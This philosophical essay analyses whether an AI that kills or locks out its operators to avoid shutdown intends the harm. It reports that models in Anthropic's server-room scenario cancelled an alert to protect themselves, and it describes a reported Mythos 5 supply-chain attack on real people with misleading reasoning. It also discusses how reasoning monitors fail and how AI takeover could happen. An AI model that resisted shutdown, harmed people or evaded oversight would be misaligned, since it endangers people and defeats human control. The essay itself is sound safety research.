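The same steps show that the AI intends the operators' inability to act and its own success. Regretting the deaths would not change the result. If they took 10 points off its score, acting would score 89 and not acting when the operators were already dead would score 90, so the AI would still intend the deaths.

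Suppose we draw death (D) and inability (N) as two separate effects of the same act, so that D = A, N = A and G = N. If we hold D at 1 and the AI does nothing, N stays at 0, the goal fails, and the AI scores 0. Holding both D and N at 1 would raise the score to 100, but holding N alone at 1 does too, so minimality excludes D. The AI no longer intends the deaths, though its act, its goal and the number of dead have not changed.

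In Disabling that also kills, the inability causes the deaths, so the equations are N = A, D = N and G = N. Holding D at 1 again scores 0, so the AI does not intend the deaths. When Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner model the looping trolley with separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley likewise intends to hit him but not to kill him. If they merge the two variables, that person does intend his death.

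| Version | How the model represents death | Score for leaving them alone, with death held fixed | Does the AI intend the deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing to disable | As the cause of inability | 100 | Yes |
| Killing to disable | As a second effect of the act | 0 | No |
| Disabling that also kills | As a result of inability | 0 | No |
| Disabling that also kills | As a second effect of the act | 0 | No |
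| Either | As one variable with inability | 100 | Yes |

When death is a second effect of the act, the two versions have the same equations, so the definition can't distinguish them. The closeness problem is now a problem of choosing the model's variables and arrows. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model in this way.

The choice can still be justified, because a causal model also implies what would happen if someone interfered with one of its variables. The model with two separate effects implies that an operator who survived would still be unable to act. That is false in Killing to disable, where an unhurt survivor could walk to the switch, so the case as described rules that model out and supports the chain. This test improves on asking whether two effects feel close, because someone could in principle check what a model implies.

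A causal model doesn't remove the difficulty entirely. An arrow from the operators' deaths to their inability treats the two as cause and effect, but if their inability consists in their being dead, there may be only one state, and the model should have one variable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest merging two variables when the agent can't imagine one without the other. That is close to Bennett's test of what people find inconceivable, and it will be just as hard to apply in borderline cases. In this case, though, the AI intends the deaths whether the model has one variable or two.

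The definitions also use the agent's own model, which may differ from ours. Under these definitions, an AI that wrongly believed its act would disable the operators before killing them would not intend their deaths, even if death was what actually stopped them. An AI whose model has no variable for death could not intend death at all. A formal definition makes it easier to describe the thin plans that troubled critics of the strict reading, but it does not resolve their objection.

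### Two more choices that change the answer

Minimality causes trouble when a plan needs people disabled at first and dead later. Suppose the operators' disability wears off after a week, but the AI needs them unable to act for the month its project takes. Disabling them ensures this for the first week, and only their deaths ensure it afterwards. If we draw the disabling as the cause of death, holding the disabling fixed is enough to bring about everything else, so minimality excludes the deaths and the AI does not intend them. If we draw death as a separate effect of the act, the AI has to secure both the disabling and the deaths, and it intends both.

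This seems wrong, since the plan relies on the deaths just as much either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a similar problem with a student who studies to get good grades and then a job. Their definition implies that she intends the grades but not the job, until they add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring.

Whether the AI intends the deaths also depends on which alternatives we compare the killing with. Suppose the AI in Killing to disable could have locked the operators out, losing 3 points, instead of killing them and losing 1. Compared only with the lock-out, killing saves it 2 points. Guaranteeing that the operators died would not reduce the loss from locking them out, so by this comparison the AI intends to save 2 points and does not intend any deaths. Compared with leaving the operators alone, it does intend the deaths. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner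 allow several alternatives at once, and if we include both here, the AI intends both the deaths and the saving. Including both is the most sensible choice, because it reflects why the AI acted at all and why it chose killing over the lock-out.

### A test that treats obstacles as side effects

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the doctrine in a formal logic so that a program could check whether an action complies with it. Their "means" operator tests whether an earlier effect is a means to a later one. The program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the earlier effect. If the later effect no longer follows from what remains, the earlier one was a means to it; otherwise, it was a side effect.

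In their simulations, the program permitted switching a trolley onto a side track but not pushing a man in front of it. If the man is deleted, nothing stops the trolley, so his death was a means. They call the definition "far from perfect" but good enough for a first attempt.

The deletion test gives the wrong answer when the victim is an obstacle. If we delete the operators from "Killing to disable", nobody is left to press the switch and the AI still achieves its goal, so the test counts their deaths as a side effect. The test detects only exploitation, where the AI needs the victim to achieve its goal, so it passes every killing meant to remove an obstacle. A safety check that relied on this test alone would approve an AI's plan to kill anyone who could stop it.

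Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's full version of the doctrine of double effect also forbids an agent to intend any bad effect. But their program can't work out what a system intends, so someone has to supply that information. They argue that intentions can't always be derived from a utility function, because an agent may value something highly, such as winning a million dollars, without intending to get it. If nobody can inspect a system's workings, they see no way to verify compliance except to trust the system to report its intentions honestly.

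### Inferring intention from behaviour

Ward and colleagues offer a way round this. If a system is good enough at choosing what serves its goals, an observer can guarantee an outcome, see whether the system changes its behaviour, and infer what it intended without asking it. They apply this test to an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right to reach a coin. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, although anyone watching it in training would have thought it was.

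They also tested GPT-4, an older language model from OpenAI. When told to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted but continued when the user mentioned an apple, so it apparently intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

Another of their tests shows how this method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives, since it stopped once the user had that knowledge. More likely, the extra sentence made it notice what the text was about, or changed how it balanced helpfulness against harm. Experimenters usually guarantee an outcome for a language model by describing it, and the description can affect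 the model's response in other ways.

### The executive in the server room

Experiments on shutdown resistance show that some models will interfere with a mechanism that would shut them down, but few of these experiments make the model choose between hurting people and merely stopping those people. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025) came closer. In its most extreme scenario, a model monitors a company's emergency alerts. Kyle, the executive in charge of shutting the model down, gets trapped in a server room with dangerous heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alert will bring the emergency services unless the model cancels it.

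Most of the models cancelled the alert, according to the software developer Simon Willison, who calls this scenario "particularly contrived". Commentary in Lawfare treats the result as a sign that the models had almost no firm limits when their own survival or goals were at stake. The scenario was deliberately artificial, and Anthropic itself called it "highly improbable", PC Gamer reported.

This case has the same structure as Killing to disable. If Kyle got out unharmed, he could go ahead with the shutdown, so cancelling the alert helps the model only if he dies or stays trapped. On the more plausible form of the strict reading, agents intend the means they choose, so a model that cancelled the alert for this reason intended his death. But the result doesn't show that the model acted for this reason. A model might also cancel an alert because it had misread its instructions or thought the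 situation was fictional.

The model's written reasoning helps only a little. PC Gamer's headline quotes a model's reasoning that its ethical framework permits self-preservation. This gives the model's goal, but that goal fits a plan to kill Kyle as well as it fits a plan to keep him away from the controls. The model's choice doesn't distinguish these plans either, because rescuing Kyle would have left him free to act and cancelling the rescue would have killed him. To learn more, the experimenters would have needed to include an option that kept Kyle alive and also prevented the shutdown.

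### How far to trust written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text closely resembles the inner speech that Chappell refuses to identify with intention, even though it looks like the most direct evidence of a plan. A model can write that it only wants to keep its operators from interfering, just as Pascal's gentleman can tell himself that he only wants a walk.

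An incident in July 2026 shows the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies.

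Someone who read only the reasoning might conclude that Mythos 5 neither intended nor expected any harm to real people. Its answers to direct questions suggest that it could at least have foreseen the harm. Its belief may have changed with the context, or the reasoning may have been a rationalisation. The investigation shows that written reasoning can be unreliable even about whether real people will get hurt, a much simpler question than whether their injuries are a means or a side effect. It doesn't show that the model aimed to harm anyone. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) likewise reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

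Training could also remove information from the reasoning. If it penalised a model for writing about deaths, the model might keep making the same plans but describe them only in terms of access, interruptions and continuity. A reader would then find the narrow intention that the strict reading describes, but could not tell whether it reflected the plan or the penalty.

Silence about death in a model's reasoning is weak evidence that death plays no part in its plan. An explicit statement that someone must die is better evidence that it does. For example, a model might write that an operator had to die because she would otherwise recover and return to the switch. It would have no obvious incentive to invent such a specific reason, unless it thought it was playing a role.

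Models do sometimes suspect that a scenario isn't real, as Mythos 5's reasoning about its targets shows. A model may spare a fictional executive because it thinks the testers want that, or kill him because it sees him as a character in a story. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still count bad behaviour as important evidence when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That is sensible, given how poor the justifications were, but such behaviour is stronger evidence that something has gone wrong than of what the model was aiming at.

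### An experiment with a price

A better experiment would offer the AI a non-lethal option that worked exactly as well as the lethal one, and vary how much the AI would give up by choosing it. The AI could use more computing time, finish later or lose points on the task, depending on what it demonstrably tries to save.

Suppose ten simulated operators are about to switch an AI off. It can kill them or lock them out, with the same chance of success, but locking them out earns it p fewer points. If the AI values each life at w points, it should lock them out whenever p is less than 10w. An AI that switches to killing when p passes 5 is treating each life as worth about half a point.

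The test should also include cases where locking the operators out is easier for the AI than killing them. This separates an AI that wants the operators dead from one that is indifferent to them, because only the first would still have a reason to kill them.

| Highest price at which the AI still chooses the lock-out | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Well above zero | It gives some weight to the operators' lives |
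| About zero | It is indifferent to their deaths and takes the cheaper option |
| Well below zero | It gives something up to have them dead, either for its own sake or for a purpose the experiment has missed |

An experimenter would first have to check that the AI believed locking the operators out would work as well as killing them. If it thought that locked-out operators might find a way back in, it could use extra resources to kill them without wanting their deaths as an end in itself.

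These prices measure how much the AI cares about lives and whether it wants deaths for their own sake. They don't show whether a plan that kills depends on the deaths, because an indifferent AI would switch methods at a price of about zero in both Killing to disable and Disabling that also kills. A second stage could separate the two. After the AI has acted, a simulated medical team offers to save the operators, and the AI can spend points to keep the team away. In one condition, the operators will survive but remain unable to reach the switch, and in the other they will recover completely.

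If the AI lets a medical team save people who will remain unable to act, but uses resources to stop a team that would restore them fully, it cares about their deaths only as a way to keep them unable to act. If it uses resources to stop the team in both cases, it has some further reason to want them dead. The test is most useful when the AI chose a method that disables people at once and kills them later. If it uses resources to block a full recovery, it was relying on the deaths to make the disability last, even if its reasoning never mentioned them. If the disability would be permanent anyway and the AI lets the medical team through, that is good evidence that the deaths were a side effect.

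Even perfect results would leave some disputes unsettled. Suppose an AI kills people because death is the easiest way to stop them, but would have let them live if they had stayed disabled. It intends their deaths on one form of the strict reading but not on the other, and both forms are consistent with everything it did in the experiment.

A more practical obstacle is that the AI may suspect it is being tested, since trapped executives and medical teams are obvious signs of a test. Experimenters could instead use an ordinary task with the same structure, in which another software agent keeps undoing the AI's work and the AI can either delete or pause it. They could vary how much effort each option takes. The results might not carry over to people, because an AI could treat programs and people very differently, but the test could at least show whether the AI will spend extra effort to delete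 the agent when pausing it would be enough.

Repeating every condition in different words, with the same options and prices, would also be worthwhile. If the AI's choices stayed the same, they would be good evidence of what its plan relied on. If rewording alone changed whether it blocked the medical team, there might be no fact, at that level of detail, about whether it had intended the operators' deaths.

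## How each view sorts the harms, including loss of control

Experiments might never settle whether an AI intended its operators' deaths, but in most versions of the case it clearly wanted them to be unable to interfere. Loss of control is easier to classify than death in that respect. But the phrase is also used for two very different losses, which makes classification harder, and the smaller loss may not be a harm at all.

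### Narrow and wide disempowerment

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that can plan, that outperform the best people at tasks such as science or military strategy, and that understand what they would gain from power over people. He argues that such systems might seek power in ways their makers never intended, until almost all of humanity had permanently lost it. In 2021 he put the chance of this catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. It doesn't matter to him whether one AI takes over or many compete, so long as people have no part in it, just as chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules the world.

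Carlsmith's definition doesn't mention deaths. He lists destruction, and even extinction, as one route to disempowerment. An AI might take that route without hating anyone if people threatened its aims or competed with it for resources. But it could also rely mainly on peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. Carlsmith calls the disempowerment "unintentional", meaning that people would not have chosen it, though the AI might have aimed at it.

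Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three things AI systems could do to people. They dominate people if they have illegitimate power over what people do. They incapacitate people if they take away the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter and friendships. (In the operators case, by contrast, "incapacitated" means only that people can't interfere with the AI.) They disenfranchise humanity if they, rather than people, make the decisions that shape civilisation.

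We need to distinguish only two kinds of loss of control for the operators case. In a narrow loss, people can no longer stop or correct one particular AI. In a wide loss, people no longer govern their own future, which is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction and observes that writers often imply that the first loss leads to the second without explaining how.

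Losing control of an AI system doesn't guarantee that humanity loses control of its future, or vice versa. If a chess-playing AI locks everyone out of its controls, humanity still governs itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes AI replacing human labour and thought bit by bit, which weakens the influence people have through voting and consumer choice. People could lose control of their future this way even if every AI system still had a working off switch.

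### Is the narrow loss intended on every view?

In every version except Expansion, the AI acts because its operators would otherwise switch it off. Its plan requires that they be unable to do so, so the AI intends their loss of control even on the strict reading, with no need to argue that the loss is "close" to something else. On Quinn's view, the AI deliberately affects the operators' power over it, and on the view about obstacles, that power is the obstacle. An AI that represented only a signal at the switch might be an exception, for the reasons Pruss gave.

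People may lose more than the plan needs. In Lock-out, nobody can correct the AI again. The AI needs to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals, but it has no reason to stop them from fixing a harmless bug, and might even benefit from the fix. On the strict reading, losing the ability to make repairs is therefore a side effect. William FitzPatrick's account of closeness suggests otherwise, because people use the same access to make repairs as to switch the AI off or change its goals, and being unable to make repairs is part of what it is to have no access.

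### Closeness and the wide loss

Whether an AI would also intend the wide loss of control depends on what it is trying to do. Bales compares a system that must give advice on a stock trade within the next minute with one that must make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method. The first has little use for control over civilisation, but the second might seek all of civilisation's resources for its goal. Taking decisions about those resources away from people would then be a means to that goal. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, goes further and argues that AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so would help with many misaligned goals.

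The closeness problem also arises for an AI whose only goal is never to be stopped. Sienicki and Sienicki describe human agency as the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Surviving humans are permanently disempowered when they have lost this influence and have no realistic way to restore it. To protect itself forever, the AI has to take away people's power to revise at least the arrangements that govern it, but it need not care who sets tax rates or school curricula. Bales points out that removing the threat humanity poses to an AI might require only restricting a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. On the strict reading, such an AI intends to end people's power over it and merely foresees whatever else they lose.

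FitzPatrick's test is whether the narrow loss constitutes the wide one or only causes it. If the AI runs one factory, the narrow loss does neither. If the AI already runs the economy, the courts and the police, losing the ability to overrule it is itself a loss of the ability to govern. If it takes over those institutions ten years after the lock-out, the wide loss is a later effect and could count as a side effect. So whether changing the passwords is an intended takeover depends on what the AI was running at the time. This dependence on circumstances looked like a weakness when the question was whether removing a womb constitutes a death. It seems more reasonable here, because taking away people's only means of overruling their government is a different act from locking them out of a chess program.

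McMahan's version of direct agency doesn't depend on whether being shut out constitutes losing self-government. If the AI deliberately shuts people out and believes this is enough to end their self-government, that wider loss is a direct harm. His account is unclear only if the AI would have to make some further choice before people lost self-government.

Bales gives two reasons why an AI might want power over people, and they match Quinn's division well. It might want to direct their labour, which is exploitative, or to prevent them from threatening it, which is eliminative. Both reasons apply only within a range of ability he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker AI couldn't control people, and a much stronger one wouldn't need their labour or face a threat from them. An AI might therefore disempower people while it passed through this zone and later leave them alone, particularly if its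 goals were modest. But even an AI with no interest in controlling people might take their resources.

### Is it a harm if nobody is hurt?

The operators in Lock-out are uninjured, but they have lost access to a machine, which is common. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. They also discuss Sven Nyholm's argument that control over others is not always good, as slavery shows. Carlsmith doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to power over the AI systems they build, and he thinks some of those systems might eventually have just claims to autonomy.

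On the other side, Bales draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that one party can dominate another without using its power. A basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't disempower them, since they consent and the coach acts for their benefit. An AI that could overrule people at any time, and had taken this power without their agreement, would dominate them even if it left them alone. This argument applies to a powerful AI but hardly to a chess program.

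Carlsmith calls humanity's disempowerment a catastrophe for a different reason. He thinks sharing power with AI may turn out to be right, but that people should choose it knowingly rather than lose control before they understand what is at stake. He accepts that the loss would matter less to someone optimistic about what the AI would do with the future, so on his account much of the harm depends on what happens afterward.

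The narrow loss seems to be a small harm in itself, but a larger one because it leaves people less protected. Someone who removes the smoke alarms from a flat has done something to the tenant even if there is never a fire. The wide loss is serious even when everyone is comfortable, because people can no longer fix anything that goes wrong later. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, the survivors of a war live pleasantly under AI rule. They don't notice the AIs building an economy that doesn't need humans, because they no longer have the power to investigate.

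Whether losing control is itself a harm affects whether people record Lock-out as an incident. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), some definitions of an AI incident include potential harm that never happened and others exclude it. Lock-out is an incident under both kinds of definition if losing control is itself a harm, but some would leave it out if losing control only makes harm more likely.

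### The five versions and the four views

In the table, "strict reading" means the more plausible form of that reading, on which an agent intends the means it has chosen. "Closeness" mainly follows FitzPatrick. "Control" means the narrow loss of control, except in Expansion. That case doesn't involve the off switch, so there "control" means the residents' say over their own land.

| Version and harm | Strict reading | Closeness | Direct agency | Obstacle removal |
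|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing to disable: deaths | Intended (disputed) | Intended | Direct | Eliminative |
| Killing to disable: control | Intended | Intended | Direct | Eliminative |
| Disabling that also kills: deaths | Side effect (disputed) | Disputed | Direct | Disputed |
| Disabling that also kills: control | Intended | Intended | Direct | Eliminative |
| Shared supply: deaths | Side effect | Side effect (disputed) | Indirect | Side effect |
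| Shared supply: control | Intended | Intended | Direct (disputed) | Eliminative |
| Lock-out: deaths | None | None | None | None |
| Lock-out: control | Intended | Intended | Direct (disputed) | Eliminative |
| Expansion: deaths | Side effect | Side effect (disputed) | Indirect (disputed) | Side effect (disputed) |
| Expansion: control | Side effect | Disputed | Indirect | Side effect (disputed) |

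The disputes are as follows.

- Killing to disable, deaths. On the other form of the strict reading, the deaths are a side effect, because a locked door would have protected the project as well.
- Disabling that also kills, deaths. On the strict reading, the AI intends the deaths if it relied on them to make the disability last. Among defenders of closeness, FitzPatrick would call later deaths a side effect, but O'Brien and Koons would call them intended if the act is of a kind that normally kills. On the view about obstacles, the disabling is eliminative, but whether the deaths are too depends on whether they belong to the removal.
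- Shared supply, deaths. The patients' deaths could count as intended if serving hospitals is part of the nature of a power grid, as O'Brien and Koons's reasoning about recruiting centres suggests.
- Shared supply and Lock-out, control. The AI deliberately takes away the operators' power to switch it off, but this is a direct harm only if losing that power is bad for them or the AI expects it to lead to something worse.
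- Expansion, deaths. FitzPatrick holds that destroying a whole area includes destroying its occupants, so people killed in the clearing might be intended victims. The deaths could be direct if the AI had first locked people out in order to build. On Quong's principle they are exploitative, because the AI uses land to which the residents have a claim.
- Expansion, control. Taking over people's land without permission arguably consists in overriding their say over it, which would make that loss intended on the closeness view. Quong's principle would again make it exploitative.

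In every version where people die, at least one view leaves room for argument about whether the AI intended the deaths. In the first four versions, everyone can agree that the AI takes away control as a means, and the only question left is how bad that is. An investigator could therefore report with some confidence that an AI had set out to disable its operators, while leaving open whether it had set out to kill them. An investigator who asked only about deaths would miss Lock-out.

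### Four ways to classify a harm

Someone who has to sort many cases needs a rule that doesn't reopen the philosophical debate each time. The four views suggest four rules:

1. Need: a harm is a means only if the AI's plan could not have succeeded without it.
2. Route: a harm is a means if the plan, as the AI carried it out, worked through that harm.
3. Deliberate effect: a harm is direct if the AI deliberately affected the victims in a way it knew would be harmful.
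4. Obstacle or resource: a harm that serves the plan is eliminative if the victims were in the way and exploitative if the AI made use of them.

Two informed reviewers would often agree about whether a death was needed, but only because so few deaths are strictly needed. They could still disagree about how long the operators had to be out of action. The route is harder to judge from a record of events. In Disabling that also kills, one reviewer might assume that the disability was permanent and another that it would have worn off, and they would classify the deaths differently. To apply the rule about deliberate effects, reviewers need to know only what the AI did to the operators and what it expected to happen, though they might still disagree about a 10% risk of death. The rule about obstacles is easy to apply to the operators but not to McMahan's hiker on the bridge. These are guesses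 about how reviewers would behave. No formal study has tested whether independent users would sort new risks reliably even with the simpler categories in *The AI risk repository*.

The rules differ more in how well they separate cases that need different remedies. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up. The versions of the operators case differ in much the same way. As Foot's test showed, the AI would have a reason to stop a rescue in Killing to disable but not in Shared supply. The rule about routes separates these cases, but under the rule about need, both sets of deaths are side effects.

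The rule about deliberate effects groups Killing to disable with Disabling that also kills, so it doesn't show which victims a medical team could save without a fight. But it does suggest forbidding AI systems to do things to people without their consent. Critch and Tsimerman imagine a strong taboo of this kind in one of their stories. It covers general-purpose AI but exempts narrower systems, and it collapses when an exempt system obtains a general-purpose system's code. Their taboo is broader than Quinn's principle because it covers any effect on a person who hasn't agreed to it, so it would protect the hospital patients too.

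The distinction between obstacles and resources matters most when people try to make themselves useful to an AI. Bales suggests that trade might discourage an AI from using force, because conflict would disrupt the trade. Being useful could therefore protect people whom the AI would otherwise eliminate, but it would also give the AI a reason to coerce them if force were a better way to get their labour.

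The kind of harm can also change during a scenario. Critch and Tsimerman's story about AIs harvesting people begins with a war in which a large part of humanity dies resisting AI rule. The survivors live under AI control until the AIs no longer need them to run the economy, and then the AIs use their bodies as fuel and building material. The rules about route and deliberate effect would classify the killing of opponents and the later harvest the same way, because both serve the AIs' plans and involve acting on the victims. Only the distinction between obstacles and resources shows that the AIs went from eliminating people to exploiting them. On a strict enough reading of need, neither set of deaths is a means, because the AIs needed only to win the war and then to obtain carbon.

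A different change occurs when residents resist an expansion, as Levin expects, and the AI starts killing them for resisting. Reviewers would detect that change under every rule except the one about need, but only if they classify each stage separately.

Combining the rules is probably the most workable procedure. For each stage, reviewers could first ask whether the AI deliberately affected people in a way it knew to be harmful, because that question needs the least evidence. If they have evidence about the plan, they could then ask whether the harm was the means by which it worked, and whether the victims were obstacles or resources. They should record loss of control separately from deaths at every stage. The rule about need adds little, though it is a useful reminder that a gentler method was available.

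### Where published typologies put obstacle removal

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sensibly propose judging any typology by whether it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but fail this test. Their typology classifies risks by accountability, meaning whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were united and whether they acted deliberately. They place an AI's incentive to stop its user from switching it off under "worse than expected", the category for well-meant technology that turns out harmful.

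This typology separates intended harms from side effects according to the intentions of the people who create the AI, not those of the AI itself. Widespread harm that a company foresees and accepts for profit is classed as wilful indifference, and harm that the creators want is classed as weaponisation. All five versions of the operators case could therefore fall into one category if the creators had good intentions. Critch and Russell classify harms by accountability because it bears closely on where to look for new risks and which policies might work. But their categories would not help anyone choose between protecting the hospital's power supply and protecting the operators.

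Critch and Tsimerman divide intentional killings of humanity by whether the intent belonged to states, other institutions, individuals or AI. If a scenario fits several categories, they put it in the earliest one on that list. An AI that killed everyone to remove a threat would be in the last category, AI, and so would one that killed everyone for materials. They say each category calls for different preventive measures but leave the measures to others. Because each scenario gets only one label, their scheme can't show that a harm changed from one kind to another.

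*The AI risk repository* uses "intentional" more loosely. It counts a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if it is unexpected. By this definition, an AI that foresaw the hospital deaths would have caused them intentionally, just as it would have killed its operators intentionally. Of the risks it could classify from published lists, 35% were intentional and 35% unintentional, but these figures don't show how many involved harm as a means. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that the AI Incident Tracker now uses the same categories for real events. A reader could therefore easily mistake a foreseen side effect there for a deliberate attack.

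The repository also classifies harms separately by type. Removing an obstacle would probably come under AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, a category that includes seeking power. Loss of human agency has its own category elsewhere in the list. Lock-out could go in both categories, which the repository allows, but it has no separate category for harm that removes an obstacle.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) rates six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions, including intent. Chin rates gradual loss of control as "unintentional" and sudden loss of control as "variable", because sudden loss requires only that the AI be competent enough to carry out a plan that ends in catastrophe. Chin also links each dimension to remedies. Those for intentional risks include checking who a company's customers are and detecting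 malicious use, while those for unintentional risks include analysing the causes of failures. The remedies for intentional risks target people who misuse AI, so they would do little about an AI that meant to disable its operators.

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sort catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and find that different types dominate at each level. They report that this helped them find several new risks, so their scheme passes half of Critch and Russell's test. The scheme also fits the point that an AI's reasons for killing people change as it grows more powerful. But sorting by power alone can't distinguish between two equally powerful systems if one kills people because they are in its way and the other because it wants their land.

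AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, an outline rather than a full typology, puts obstacle removal in its own branch. In that branch, an AI has reason to destroy humanity because people oppose its goals. In another, AI systems gradually gain control of the future by accumulating power and resources. This is close to the difference between Killing to disable and Expansion, and the outline gives a reason for it, which is that people's deaths remove a threat only in the first branch.

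In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky gives a more general reason for keeping such cases apart. He thinks an AI that aims for the wrong state of the world is much more dangerous than one that does incidental damage. If people block one route, an AI with such an aim can look for another. That is a good reason to treat the removal of obstacles as a warning sign even when nobody dies, as in Lock-out. It is a weaker reason to worry less about Expansion, because the AI there is still pursuing an aim, even though the deaths are incidental, and would have a reason to remove anyone who tried to stop it.
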